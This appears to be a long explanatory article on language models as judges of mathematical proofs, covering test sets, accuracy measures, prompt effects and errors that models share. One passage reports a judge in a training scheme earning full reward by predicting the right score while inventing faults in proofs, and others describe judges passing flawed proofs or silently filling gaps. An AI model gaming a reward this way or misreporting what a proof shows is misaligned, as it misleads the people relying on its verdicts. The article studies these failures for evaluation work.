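# Language models as judges of reasoning: accuracy, shared blind spots and shared training data

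## What it means for one language model to check another's reasoning

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Such models now solve competition problems, write proofs of research-level theorems and produce long technical arguments in ordinary prose. Increasingly, another language model is the first to check whether those arguments are correct. An LLM judge is a language model that reads a piece of reasoning and gives an opinion on whether it is correct. Much of the research on such judges concerns mathematics, where experts can usually settle whether an argument is valid.

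### What a judge receives and returns

Suppose a model has to prove that n² − 1 is divisible by 8 whenever n is an odd whole number, and it writes:

1. n² − 1 = (n − 1)(n + 1).
2. Because n is odd, n − 1 and n + 1 are both even, so their product is divisible by 4.
3. The product is therefore also divisible by 2.
4. A number divisible by 4 and by 2 is divisible by 4 × 2 = 8, so n² − 1 is divisible by 8.

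The statement is true, but the proof is wrong. Step 4 misapplies the theorem that if a and b both divide a number and have no common factor, then a × b also divides it. The theorem doesn't apply here because 4 and 2 share the factor 2. For example, 4 and 2 both divide 12, but 8 does not. The proof can be fixed by using the fact that n − 1 and n + 1 are consecutive even numbers, so one is a multiple of 4 and the other is a multiple of 2, which makes their product a multiple of 8.

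A judge's simplest output is a verdict of correct or incorrect. Many judges instead give a grade from 0 to 7, the scale of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and a cut-off turns the grade into a verdict. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) counted a proof as correct only if human graders had given it a 7, and separately checked what changed if a 6 also counted. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a coarser scale: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatal error or critical gap. Reasonable graders could give the proof above 0.5 or 0, depending on whether they see step 4 as a missing detail or a false inference.

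A judge can also list the errors or say where they are. In *FaithSieve* (2026) the output is either "correct" or the number of the first wrong step, which here would be 4. A judge that answers 3 is right that the reasoning contains an error but wrong about where it first occurs, so *FaithSieve* scores the verdict and the location separately. Shao and colleagues saw the same weakness in their training scheme, where a judge could earn full reward by predicting the right score while inventing faults in the proof. They added what they call meta-verification, a second check on whether the reported faults exist and justify the score.

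A judge's task also depends on the material it is given. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares two settings. In reference-based grading, the judge gets the problem, the candidate proof, a correct solution and a marking scheme. For the proof above, the scheme might give two points for steps 1 and 2 and five for showing that one factor is a multiple of 4. The judge can then check for that argument, find it missing, and award 2 out of 7. In blind grading, the judge gets only the problem and the proof, so it has to find the gap without a reference. A proof of a new result has to be graded blind because there is no reference solution to compare it with.

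Giving a model a solution to the problem may help it judge a proof less than one would expect. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a range of 2025 models judging competition proofs, and accuracy changed by between −2.7 and +4.7 percentage points.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Checking a final answer is much simpler than checking a proof. If the problem were instead to find the largest whole number that divides n² − 1 for every odd n, the answer would be 8. A short program could compare a model's answer with the answer key without reading steps 1 to 4. The flawed proof, with the added remark that n = 3 gives exactly 8, would therefore get full marks.

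Language models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) covers 10,734 pieces of reasoning from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. By its scoring rule, 50–69% of the correct answers, depending on the model, rested on flawed reasoning. Larger models do better, though unevenly. Dekoninck and colleagues had experts read the proofs behind correct answers to 2025 competition problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had similar final-answer scores, but also requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof. Both models are now outdated, but the result shows why final-answer scores are a poor guide to which model reasons soundly.

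Many problems require a proof, so there is no final answer to compare. A model that learned mathematics from rewards for correct final answers has had little practice at spotting bad arguments. Shao and colleagues report that such models often declare incorrect proofs valid, even when the logical flaws are obvious.

### What people use judges for

The most routine use of a language model as a judge is scoring benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for comparing models. A lenient judge inflates the scores. If a model proves 40 out of 100 theorems correctly, and the judge passes all of those plus 12 of the 60 failed proofs, the published score is 52.

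Developers also use judges to choose among a model's outputs. Dekoninck and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write eight proofs per problem and then pick one. Picking by verdict or by grade raised the share of correct proofs from 26% to 36%, and comparing the proofs in pairs raised it to 47%. A judge's scores can also serve as a reward in training. Shao and colleagues first trained a judge to match expert scores, then trained a proof-writing model to earn high scores from that judge. In the last two rounds they used no human labels. The judge examined each new proof many times, and if it never found a fault that survived meta-verification, the proof entered the training data as correct. These labels agreed well with experts in the team's quality checks. However, if the judge misses an error every time, the flawed proof is used to train the next judge as an example of good mathematics.

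Refereeing is the use that reaches the most people. Google Research's *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* describes a programme that checked papers for authors before they submitted to STOC 2026, a leading theory conference. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, later offered the tool to its own authors, noting that 94% of participants in the STOC pilot had found the feedback helpful. That figure measures satisfaction and is weak evidence of how many errors the tool missed. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) applied a checker built on GPT-5 to AI papers that had already passed peer review.

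### Why experts cannot read everything

People take a long time to check reasoning carefully. Labelling 200 model-written solutions step by step for *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) took more than 500 hours of human work, or about two and a half hours per solution, even though the annotators had the official solutions. Dekoninck and colleagues' 13 expert judges worked faster, grading just over 5,000 proofs in four weeks, but most of those problems were at high-school level, and part of the speed came from a language model. After the first several hundred proofs, o4-mini gave the graders a list of possible issues in each proof. Agreement between o4-mini and the graders did not change significantly afterwards, which is reassuring, but even a human gold standard may have been produced with a model's help.

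Epoch AI, which runs mathematical benchmarks, calls checking ordinary-language proofs "extremely labor intensive" and a problem for evaluating AI at scale. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. The rest need a person or a model to read them. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object to the whole exercise. They argue that a theorem becomes knowledge only once people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and that human attention for this is finite. One can accept that attention is limited without sharing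 their objection.

Experts also make mistakes and disagree. Two annotators working for Ospanov and colleagues gave the same grade on the 0 to 7 scale only 58% of the time, though they were within a point of each other 85% of the time. OpenAI says in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), an account of ten attempts at research-level problems, that it first believed its proof for the second problem was likely correct, but changed its mind after the official commentary and further analysis by outside mathematicians. Its process had included an exchange between ChatGPT and the model that wrote the proofs, partly for verification.

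### Two ways to be wrong

A judge that gives verdicts can make two kinds of mistake.

| | The proof is correct | The proof is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| **The judge passes it** | right | false acceptance |
| **The judge fails it** | false rejection | right |

The literature has no settled names for the errors a judge can make. Shao and colleagues report high false-positive rates, meaning that models often accept invalid proofs. Naik and colleagues call the same mistake a false negative, which makes sense if the goal is to detect errors. A reader who compares "false positive rates" across papers without checking the definition can mistake the worse judge for the better one.

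Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, depends heavily on the mix of proofs. In the test set of Dekoninck and colleagues only 36% of the proofs were correct, so a judge that rejected everything unread would have scored 64%. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of correct proofs accepted + share of flawed proofs rejected)

The judge that rejects everything now gets ½ × (0 + 100%) = 50%, and so does one that accepts everything. Balanced accuracy is the same whichever class a paper calls positive, but it treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. A judge that accepts every correct proof and 30% of the flawed ones has a balanced accuracy of 85%, as does one that rejects every flawed proof and 30% of the correct ones. Only the first judge passes flawed proofs, which matters a great deal to someone relying on a pass.

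Language models can also give different verdicts on the same proof from one run to the next. Naik and colleagues measure this as self-consistency, the share of proofs that receive the same verdict in three runs with the same instructions. If a judge accepts a proof 90% of the time and the runs are independent, all three verdicts will match 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³). High self-consistency is convenient, but it isn't evidence of accuracy, because a judge that accepts every proof is perfectly self-consistent.

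A model family is a group of models that come from one developer or build on one base model. For example, GPT-5.2 and the smaller, openly available GPT-OSS belong to the same family because OpenAI developed both.

### Is checking easier than solving?

Many people who build these systems assume that checking reasoning is easier than producing it. *Variation in Verification* (2025) credits the name for this idea, "verification asymmetry", to Wei, and there are some good arguments for it. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) treats a proof as a chain of deductions from a starting point to a conclusion. The solver has to find a chain that connects the two, while the checker only has to confirm that each link in a given chain holds. *The Future of Facts* (2026) adds a reason specific to language models. A verdict is a choice between a couple of words, whereas a written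 answer requires a long series of choices, each of which adds to the difficulty.

There is some experimental evidence that models check steps more accurately than they write them. Pandit and colleagues had three models check their own solutions to olympiad problems. For each problem, they compared the share of steps the model had written correctly with the share it then labelled correctly, and the second was higher in nearly every case. But a model can achieve this while missing most of its errors. If it labels every step as correct, its checking score equals its solving score, so it only has to flag more wrong steps than correct ones to score higher. The weaker judges in the same study passed nearly every step.

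The argument from chains also assumes that every step is written down, but proofs in ordinary language omit steps. When the word "clearly" stands in for a step, the checker has to decide whether an argument exists that would fill the gap, which is a small proving problem of its own. The checker also has to know the exact conditions of any theorem the proof cites, and these are often missing from the text. Step 4 of the example fails in this way.

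Being good at solving problems can even make a model worse at checking proofs. A capable model can easily fill in the missing line about consecutive even numbers and then pass the proof as if it had included that line. Naik and colleagues found that every model they examined did this, and that each also approved flawed steps after simply repeating them. One of their prompts includes the instruction "Do not fill in gaps yourself." Pandit and colleagues give examples from IMO-level problems. One proof made a general claim but established it for only a single input. Another used Weyl's equidistribution theorem, a result about how evenly certain sequences spread out, but covered only one of the necessary cases. The same judge passed both steps, while human annotators rejected them.

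*From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found with older models that problems that were hard to solve were also hard to judge, and that judges had most trouble when both answers were wrong. Shao and colleagues go further and say that checking a proof in ordinary language was no easier for models than writing one, so they trained a judge specially. Checking a proof is probably easier than writing it when the proof spells everything out, and this advantage shrinks or disappears as the proof leaves more to the reader.

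### When two models agree

In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, reports that GPT-6.1 Sol, searching for counterexamples to published theorems, found major errors in about 6% of 656 papers posted between January 2025 and July 2026. For 137 papers from August and September 2026, the figure was 1.5%. Gehrunger thinks it fell probably because authors had begun to run AI checks themselves and fix what they found. He also allows that more of the recent papers contain AI-written arguments, in which errors may be harder for a model to find. The drop alone therefore doesn't show whether the recent papers have fewer errors or the model missed more of them.

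Agreement between human graders can also hide shared errors. When Dekoninck and colleagues had two experts grade the same proof, the verdicts matched 90.4% of the time. They estimated each expert's error rate, p, at about 5% by solving 0.904 = (1 − p)² + p², where the two terms are the probabilities that both graders are right and that both are wrong. This equation holds only if the graders err independently. If they tended to overlook the same subtle errors, they could have agreed just as often while being wrong more often.

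Two language models may have been trained on much of the same text, and one may even have been trained on the other's output. The second model's agreement with the first may therefore be only weak evidence that a proof is correct.

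## Testing a judge on competition proofs graded by experts

The most direct way to test a judge is to give it proofs that experts have already graded. Most of these tests use competition problems, which are hard but self-contained, and have official solutions and established rules for scoring incomplete proofs.

### Building a test set

A test set needs both correct and flawed proofs, each with a grade that people trust. Most builders ask language models to solve hard problems and keep the failures along with the successes. Dekoninck and colleagues built the first large collection of this kind, the Open Proof Corpus, with 5,062 proofs of 1,010 problems and a human verdict on each proof. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced IMO-GradingBench, which has 1,000 model-written solutions to 30 IMO-level problems. IMO medallists wrote 18 of those problems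 from scratch, and experts graded every solution from 0 to 7.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) presents ProofBench, a set of 435 proofs for 145 problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a marking scheme for each problem from the official solutions, and experts considered about 85% of the schemes reasonable. Five experts then graded the proofs, using the schemes as a guide to the expected solutions but giving equal credit to other valid approaches.

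The alternative is to plant errors in correct solutions. Ospanov and colleagues did this between January and April 2026 with the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). For each new solution, they drew a target grade at random, then introduced errors into the reference solution that would lower it to that grade under the marking scheme. The resulting 48 solutions contain 71 errors: 27 logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems, 12 conceptual errors, 8 calculation errors and 6 incomplete justifications.

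A builder who plants the errors knows exactly what is wrong with each proof and how serious it is. This matters because a judge may be good at finding one type of error and poor at finding another. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, built a separate judge for each of four common flaws. The judge for logical gaps matched human labels 96% of the time, while the judge for calculation mistakes matched them only 71% of the time.

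But planted errors may not resemble the ones models make. A model that fails to solve a problem often goes wrong from the start, whereas a solution with planted errors is a polished human argument with a few bad lines. If the judge also has the reference solution, it can look for where the two texts differ.

Ospanov and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produce another 200 solutions with planted errors. Judges' grades matched the intended grades more closely on these than on the human-made ones, which suggests that the model's errors were easier to spot. The intended grades were also imperfect. When experts checked 50 of Claude's solutions, their grade was within a point of the intended one 83% of the time.

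### How far graders agree with each other

A test can't measure a judge more precisely than its human grades allow. In ProofBench, 41% of the proofs had more than one grader, and their grades were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. Dekoninck and colleagues' graders agreed 90.4% of the time. When they disagreed, it was usually because one of them had overlooked an error, which clearer instructions would not have prevented.

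People often treat agreement between graders as a ceiling for the judge. The true ceiling is a little higher. Dekoninck and colleagues' equation for two human graders extends to a judge that is right with probability a and a grader who is wrong with probability p:

agreement = a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p

If p is 5%, as they estimate, a perfect judge would agree with the human verdicts 95% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5, the best judge they tested in 2025, agreed 89.3% of the time with one reading of each proof and 90.8% by majority vote over five readings. Solving for a gives true accuracies of about 94% and 95%, which makes GPT-5 as accurate as one of the human graders.

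Dekoninck and colleagues concluded that language models had reached human level as judges. Their test had only 292 proofs, so the margin of error is about three and a half points. The calculation of GPT-5's accuracy also assumes independent errors, as it did for two human graders, so any shared oversights would mean that GPT-5's true accuracy is lower than calculated.

Grades from 0 to 7 need a different measure, because a judge that gives 6 when the expert gave 7 has done much better than one that gives 0. The usual choice is quadratic weighted kappa. It compares the squared gaps between the judge's grades and the expert's with the gaps that would arise by chance:

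kappa = 1 − (average squared gap) ÷ (average squared gap if the judge's grades were dealt out at random)

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and assigning grades at random gives 0 on average. Squaring the gaps makes a four-point error count 16 times as much as a one-point error. The following table shows three imaginary judges grading four proofs.

| | Grades for the four proofs | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
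| Expert | 0, 2, 5, 7 | |
| Careful judge | 1, 2, 6, 7 | 0.96 |
| Generous judge | 5, 6, 7, 7 | 0.27 |
| Judge that always gives 7 | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 0 |

The generous judge never ranks a worse proof above a better one, but its kappa is poor because it inflates the grades. An ordinary correlation coefficient doesn't show this inflation, and the judge's grades have a correlation of 0.95 with the expert's. OpenAI's older GPT-4o also inflated grades on the automatically damaged solutions. Its grades had a correlation of 0.53 with the intended ones but a kappa of only 0.12, because it graded 3.4 points too high on average.

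### Twenty judges on planted errors

Ospanov and colleagues' two human annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.76. The team set a minimum standard of 0.70, taken from guidelines for the automated scoring of school tests. None of the 20 models they tested reached 0.70. The table below gives the kappa of ten of them on the 48 human-made solutions, with each model's grades averaged over 16 runs. "Thinking" means the model wrote out a long chain of reasoning before it answered.

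| Judge | With reference and marking scheme | Blind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (thinking) | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (thinking) | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.03 |

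The best blind score, 0.53, is far below the human figure. Even this score may overstate the judges' ability, because the USAMO problems and their solutions have been public since 2025 and could be in the models' training data.

Three of the judges in the table did better without the reference and marking scheme. Ospanov and colleagues think that weaker models treat the scheme as a list of points to hand out, and award most of them whenever the proof contains something that looks right. The average grades fit this explanation. On average, Qwen3.5-27B's grades were 1.8 points too high with the reference and scheme, but almost exactly right without them.

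The test has only 48 solutions to six problems, so differences of a few hundredths between judges mean little. The gap between the best blind judge and the human annotators is harder to attribute to chance.

### Grading by defending each grade

Ospanov and colleagues also proposed another grading method, based on the idea that it's easier to assess a proposed grade than to come up with one. The model first writes a defence of every possible grade from 0 to 7, then acts as a referee and rates how fair a given grade is on a scale from 1 to 5.

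Since the referee's ratings vary from one run to the next, each grade may need several. The method decides where to spend them with a bandit algorithm, named after a gambler who has to choose among slot machines with unknown payouts. It tries each grade once, and then in every round picks the grade with the highest value of

average rating + c√(2 ln t ÷ N)

where t is the number of the round, N is how often the referee has already rated that grade, and c sets how much the method explores. The ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The second term is large for grades with few ratings, so a grade that got an unlucky low rating can have another chance. The team used 16 rounds, half of which go on trying each grade once.

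They report that this improved kappa over the method of Ma and colleagues by an average of 26.4% across four judges, but the gains were very uneven. Compared with a majority vote over 16 runs with Ma and colleagues' prompt, kappa rose from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, from 0.41 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.27 to 0.35 for Kimi K2.5. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest of the four, it stayed at 0.66. Averaging DeepSeek-V4-Flash's grades over 16 ordinary runs gave 0.69.

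Much of the benefit seems to come from reducing overly generous grading. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's grades went from 1.3 points too high to 0.3, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's grades were not too high to begin with. The method needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it can't help with blind grading.

Training on planted errors has a similar limit. The team trained two Qwen3.5 models on the automatically damaged solutions and tested them on others of the same kind. When the models were given the reference and marking scheme, kappa rose from 0.02 to 0.35 for the smaller model and from 0.36 to 0.47 for the larger one. In blind grading, kappa stayed below 0.1 for both. The models seem to have learned to apply a marking scheme, but not to find errors without one.

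### Passing or failing a proof without a reference

Most people who use a judge care more about whether a proof is correct than about its precise grade. In April 2026, Naik and colleagues tested six models on this simpler yes-or-no question, without references or marking schemes. They used IMO-GradingBench, ProofBench and a third set called ProofArena. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were leading commercial models at the time. The other four were smaller open models: GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion parameters, and Qwen3.5 with 35 and 122 billion.

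Averaged over three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for the smaller Qwen3.5 to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on its low reasoning setting. The range is narrow given how much the models differ in size, but the gap comes almost entirely from accepting incorrect proofs. The small models did this at a rate 13.3 points higher on average than the commercial models, while they rejected correct proofs at a similar or lower rate, with an average difference of 1.1 points. For someone who relies on a pass, the disadvantage of using a small model is therefore larger than the overall accuracy suggests.

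Among the commercial models, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning accepted 5% of the flawed proofs in IMO-GradingBench, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with low reasoning accepted 14%.

The wording of the prompt had a larger effect than the choice of model. The three prompts contained almost no grading instructions, a general rubric for scoring, and instructions to check every step strictly. The strict prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%, the largest drop of any model. With that prompt, most judges accepted almost no incorrect proofs, but only because they also rejected many correct ones. Naik and colleagues suggest that a judge checking line by line may miss how a later part of the proof resolves an apparent problem in an earlier one. A published accuracy figure therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, and may not hold with different instructions.

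The small models were also less consistent with themselves, by up to 25% compared with the commercial models. On ProofBench, the smaller Qwen3.5 gave the same verdict three times in a row for 76.8% of proofs. Longer reasoning made all the models more consistent. Combining verdicts from several different prompts made the small models both more accurate and more consistent.

### Two ways in which a judge accepts a flawed proof

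Naik and colleagues identified the two habits described earlier (repeating a flawed step and filling a gap) by reading the explanations that came with wrong verdicts. They illustrate both with examples from GPT-OSS-120B, which judged proofs from IMO-GradingBench using the prompt with few instructions.

In one case, the proof combined inequalities invalidly. A simple example of this kind of error is arguing that if a < b and c < d, then a − c < b − d. With a = 1, b = 2, c = 0 and d = 5, this would mean that 1 is less than −3. The judge restated the flawed step almost word for word and declared it valid. Its explanation looked like a check but contained no test of whether the conclusion followed.

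In the other case, the proof left out part of a case analysis. The judge identified the need for a justification there, supplied its own, and passed the proof as if the author had written it. The judge's mathematics may well have been good, but it reported whether the theorem could be proved rather than whether this text proves it.

How much the invented justification matters depends on how the verdict will be used. In competition grading it is a mistake, because a proof loses points for missing cases. A researcher who only wants to know whether a lemma is true may not mind that the judge completed the argument, as long as the completion is correct and marked as an addition. If it is unmarked, it hides the gap, which is the part a human reader most needs to check.

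GPT-OSS-120B caught both errors when it was given different instructions. For the inequality, the prompt told the model to identify the premises of every step and check whether the conclusion follows from them. For the missing cases, the prompt told it to repair the proof and fail it if any repair was needed, so that its habit of filling gaps would expose them. The model could therefore detect both errors, but a general prompt did not lead it to check for them.

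Stricter prompts can make a judge reject correct proofs. Some of the specialised prompts that Naik and colleagues tried led GPT-OSS-120B to reject as many as 37.3% of them. Even with the most sceptical prompt, which told it to assume that the proof was wrong, the model found the actual error in only 108 of 140 flawed proofs. The error locations came from GPT-5 Mini, which had the reference solution, and the team checked a sample of 15 by hand.

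### What a reference solution changes

Ma and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on this question, because they ran the same judges with and without each piece of help. The table shows how far each judge's grade was from the expert's on ProofBench in 2025, in points, on average. Lower numbers are better.

| Judge | No help | Reference only | Marking scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
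| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The reference solution helped every judge, but the marking scheme helped much more. Once a judge had the scheme, adding the reference improved only o3.

Some of this improvement comes from having the scoring conventions, which don't matter to someone who only needs a pass or a fail, so the scheme didn't necessarily make the judges better at finding errors. A judge without the scheme may correctly identify a missing lemma but not deduct the two points that the scheme assigns to it. The experts graded with the same schemes, so a judge that has them applies the experts' own rules.

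For pass or fail verdicts, the reference seems to matter less. Adding it changed accuracy by only a few points in either direction in Dekoninck and colleagues' test. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, makes the case that it matters a good deal for cheap judges. This study from August 2026 gave every judge the reference solution but withheld the marking scheme, and counted a grade of 6 or 7 as a pass. On 200 solutions from IMO-GradingBench, the judges' verdicts agreed with the human ones at these rates:

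| Judge | Agreement with human verdicts | Cost of 200 gradings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high reasoning) | 84.0% | $28.61 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | $0.71 |
| Failing every proof | 71.5% | $0 |

Two of the three cheap judges did as well as the expensive ones, at a small fraction of the price. Naik and colleagues had found small models about ten points behind when grading without a reference. Grayzel suggests that the gap closed because a judge with a reference has less to work out itself.

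This is plausible, but Grayzel didn't run the judges without the reference. The two studies also differ in their prompts, in how long the models reasoned, and in whether a 6 counts as a pass. In an exploratory run, changing only the reasoning time raised GPT-OSS-120B's agreement from 72% at the lowest setting to 84% at the highest. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the same 84.0% when it used a quarter as much reasoning.

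With a reference, a cheap judge can probably replace an expensive one for routine grading of known problems. Grayzel doesn't extend the claim to proofs without a reference, and Naik and colleagues' results suggest that small models do worse on those, mainly by accepting more flawed proofs.

### Why tests of the same judge disagree

GPT-5 seems to judge proofs as well as a human in Dekoninck and colleagues' 2025 test and much worse than one in Ospanov and colleagues' 2026 test. Both results can be right because the tasks differed. In the first, GPT-5 had to give a yes or no verdict on natural errors, mostly in high-school problems, while in the second it had to give exact grades to olympiad proofs that someone had carefully altered to introduce flaws.

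The number of near misses in a test set probably explains a good part of such differences. Grayzel looked at the 45 flawed proofs in IMO-GradingBench that all three cheap judges accepted. Human graders had given 32 of them a 4 or a 5, meaning they were mostly right but had a real gap. The judges could only answer 0, 1, 6 or 7, so a judge that would otherwise have given a 5 had to round, and rounding up meant passing the proof. The same judges would score considerably better on a test set full of hopeless attempts.

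The ranking of judges is even less stable than their scores. On the 200 solutions above, GPT-OSS-120B came first. On all 1,000, DeepSeek-V4-Flash led the cheap judges with 87.3%, followed by GPT-OSS-120B with 84.2% and Gemma-4-31B with 80.1%. On ProofBench the order of these three reversed, and Gemma came first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepted 81% of the correct proofs in IMO-GradingBench but only 61% in ProofBench. A published ranking may not hold for other proofs, so someone choosing a judge should test the candidates on proofs like those it will check.

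A judge's grades also vary between runs. When Grayzel had GPT-OSS-120B grade the same 200 solutions four times, its agreement ranged from 82.9% to 87.5%, and the table shows its best run. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) compares judges' grades with human grades on 90 proofs. Grades from a single run of Nemotron, an open model from Nvidia, correlated at 0.56 with the human grades, and averaging five runs raised this to 0.73.

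Changing to a new version of the judge can also shift every score. In the same October 2026 paper, Gemini 2.5 graded proofs 0.34 points higher than Gemini 3.1 did with the same proofs and marking schemes. The older version gave partial credit for work that the newer one scored at zero, and the human grades were closer to the newer one's. If a team changes judges halfway through comparing two proof-writing models, it could mistake this shift for a difference between the models.

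Recent results can look very good. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (October 2026) describes a judge that has the reference solution and passes any proof it grades 5 or higher. A panel of IMO medallists reviewed 50 of its gradings and agreed with 48 of the verdicts. In the other two, the judge had failed a correct proof, so the panel found no false acceptances among the 50.

However, the panel considered only 12 of the 50 proofs flawed. A judge that accepts one flawed proof in five would still have about a 7% chance of rejecting all 12 (0.8¹²). To show with 95% confidence that it accepts fewer than one in a hundred, a judge would have to reject about 300 flawed proofs without accepting any. Most of the judges in this section date from spring 2026 or earlier. Newer models may well do better, but if they do, measuring how often they still fail will take more flawed proofs.

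## Testing a judge on university and research mathematics

Competition proofs are short and self-contained, but proofs in graduate courses and research papers are often much longer, quote theorems from elsewhere, and leave out steps the author expects a specialist to fill in. They also rarely come with a marking scheme, so the judge has to decide whether a missing argument is a normal omission or a gap. Few people can grade such proofs, so most of the test sets are small.

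### Scoring the reasons as well as the verdict

A judge that fails a flawed proof for the wrong reason can lead the author to repair the wrong line.

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores the judge's reasons too. Its test set has 888 model-written proofs of problems at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level. Reviewers with PhD-level training marked each error in the proofs as fatal if it broke the argument, or recoverable if a small correction would fix it.

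One of the proofs is meant to show that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area. It shows that only a circle could be the shortest curve, and concludes that the circle is the shortest. The reviewers marked this as a fatal error because the proof never shows that a shortest curve exists. The same reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest positive whole number, because any other number n is smaller than n², so only 1 could be the largest. An earlier step also contains a sign convention mistake, which is recoverable.

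In Kong and colleagues' version of meta-verification, a second model compares the judge's report with the reviewers' notes and gives one of four scores. For the proof about the circle, the scores would be:

| The judge's report | Score |
|---|---|
| Names the missing existence proof and the sign error | 1 |
| Names only the missing existence proof | 0.75 |
| Names only the sign error | 0.5 |
| Finds nothing wrong | 0 |

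An objection counts only if it concerns the same step as the reviewers' objection and gives essentially the same reason. Inventing faults lowers the score. The second model, GPT-OSS-120B, is a poor judge of these proofs, but comparing a report with an expert's notes is much easier than finding an error. Its scores agreed with those of human experts 96.7% of the time. Shao and colleagues' meta-verifier had a harder task, because it had to decide from the proof alone whether a reported fault was real.

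The next table shows six of the 11 judges that Kong and colleagues tested, all without reference solutions. The last column is balanced F1, the harmonic mean of a judge's scores on correct and flawed proofs:

balanced F1 = 2ab ÷ (a + b)

where a and b are the two scores. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower score, so a judge can't make up for accepting flawed proofs by also accepting the correct ones.

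| Judge | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Score on flawed proofs, counting reasons | Balanced F1, counting reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 50.8 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0 | 51.0 |
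| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0 | 47.9 |

Every judge looks better when only its verdict is scored. Across all 11 judges, counting the reasons as well lowered the score on flawed proofs by an average of 12.3 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best judge overall, rejected 70.6% of the flawed proofs but scored only 55.8 on them, or about 0.79 per rejection. A rejection for the wrong reason still earns 0.5, so as many as four in ten of its rejections could have been for the wrong reason if the rest earned full credit, but the average score doesn't show how many were.

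The larger problem is that the judges accept flawed proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-OSS-120B accepted over 95% of the correct proofs, but also more than 60% of the flawed ones.

These rates don't apply to an ordinary set of proofs, because Kong and colleagues selected difficult cases. They had a small model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, judge each proof several times and kept the proofs on which its verdicts varied. Gemini 3.1 Pro's balanced accuracy was 71.5% here, compared with 87.7% on competition proofs in Naik and colleagues' tests. Some of that drop comes from the harder mathematics and some from the selection of deceptive proofs. The two studies also used different prompts and reasoning settings.

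### Judges that are too strict

GPT-5.5 rejected 95 correct proofs. In 94 of these cases, it treated a conventional omission, an equivalent formulation or a harmless choice of notation as an error. Intern-S2-Preview-35B rejected only 17 correct proofs, but it accepted 251 flawed ones, compared with 112 for GPT-5.5.

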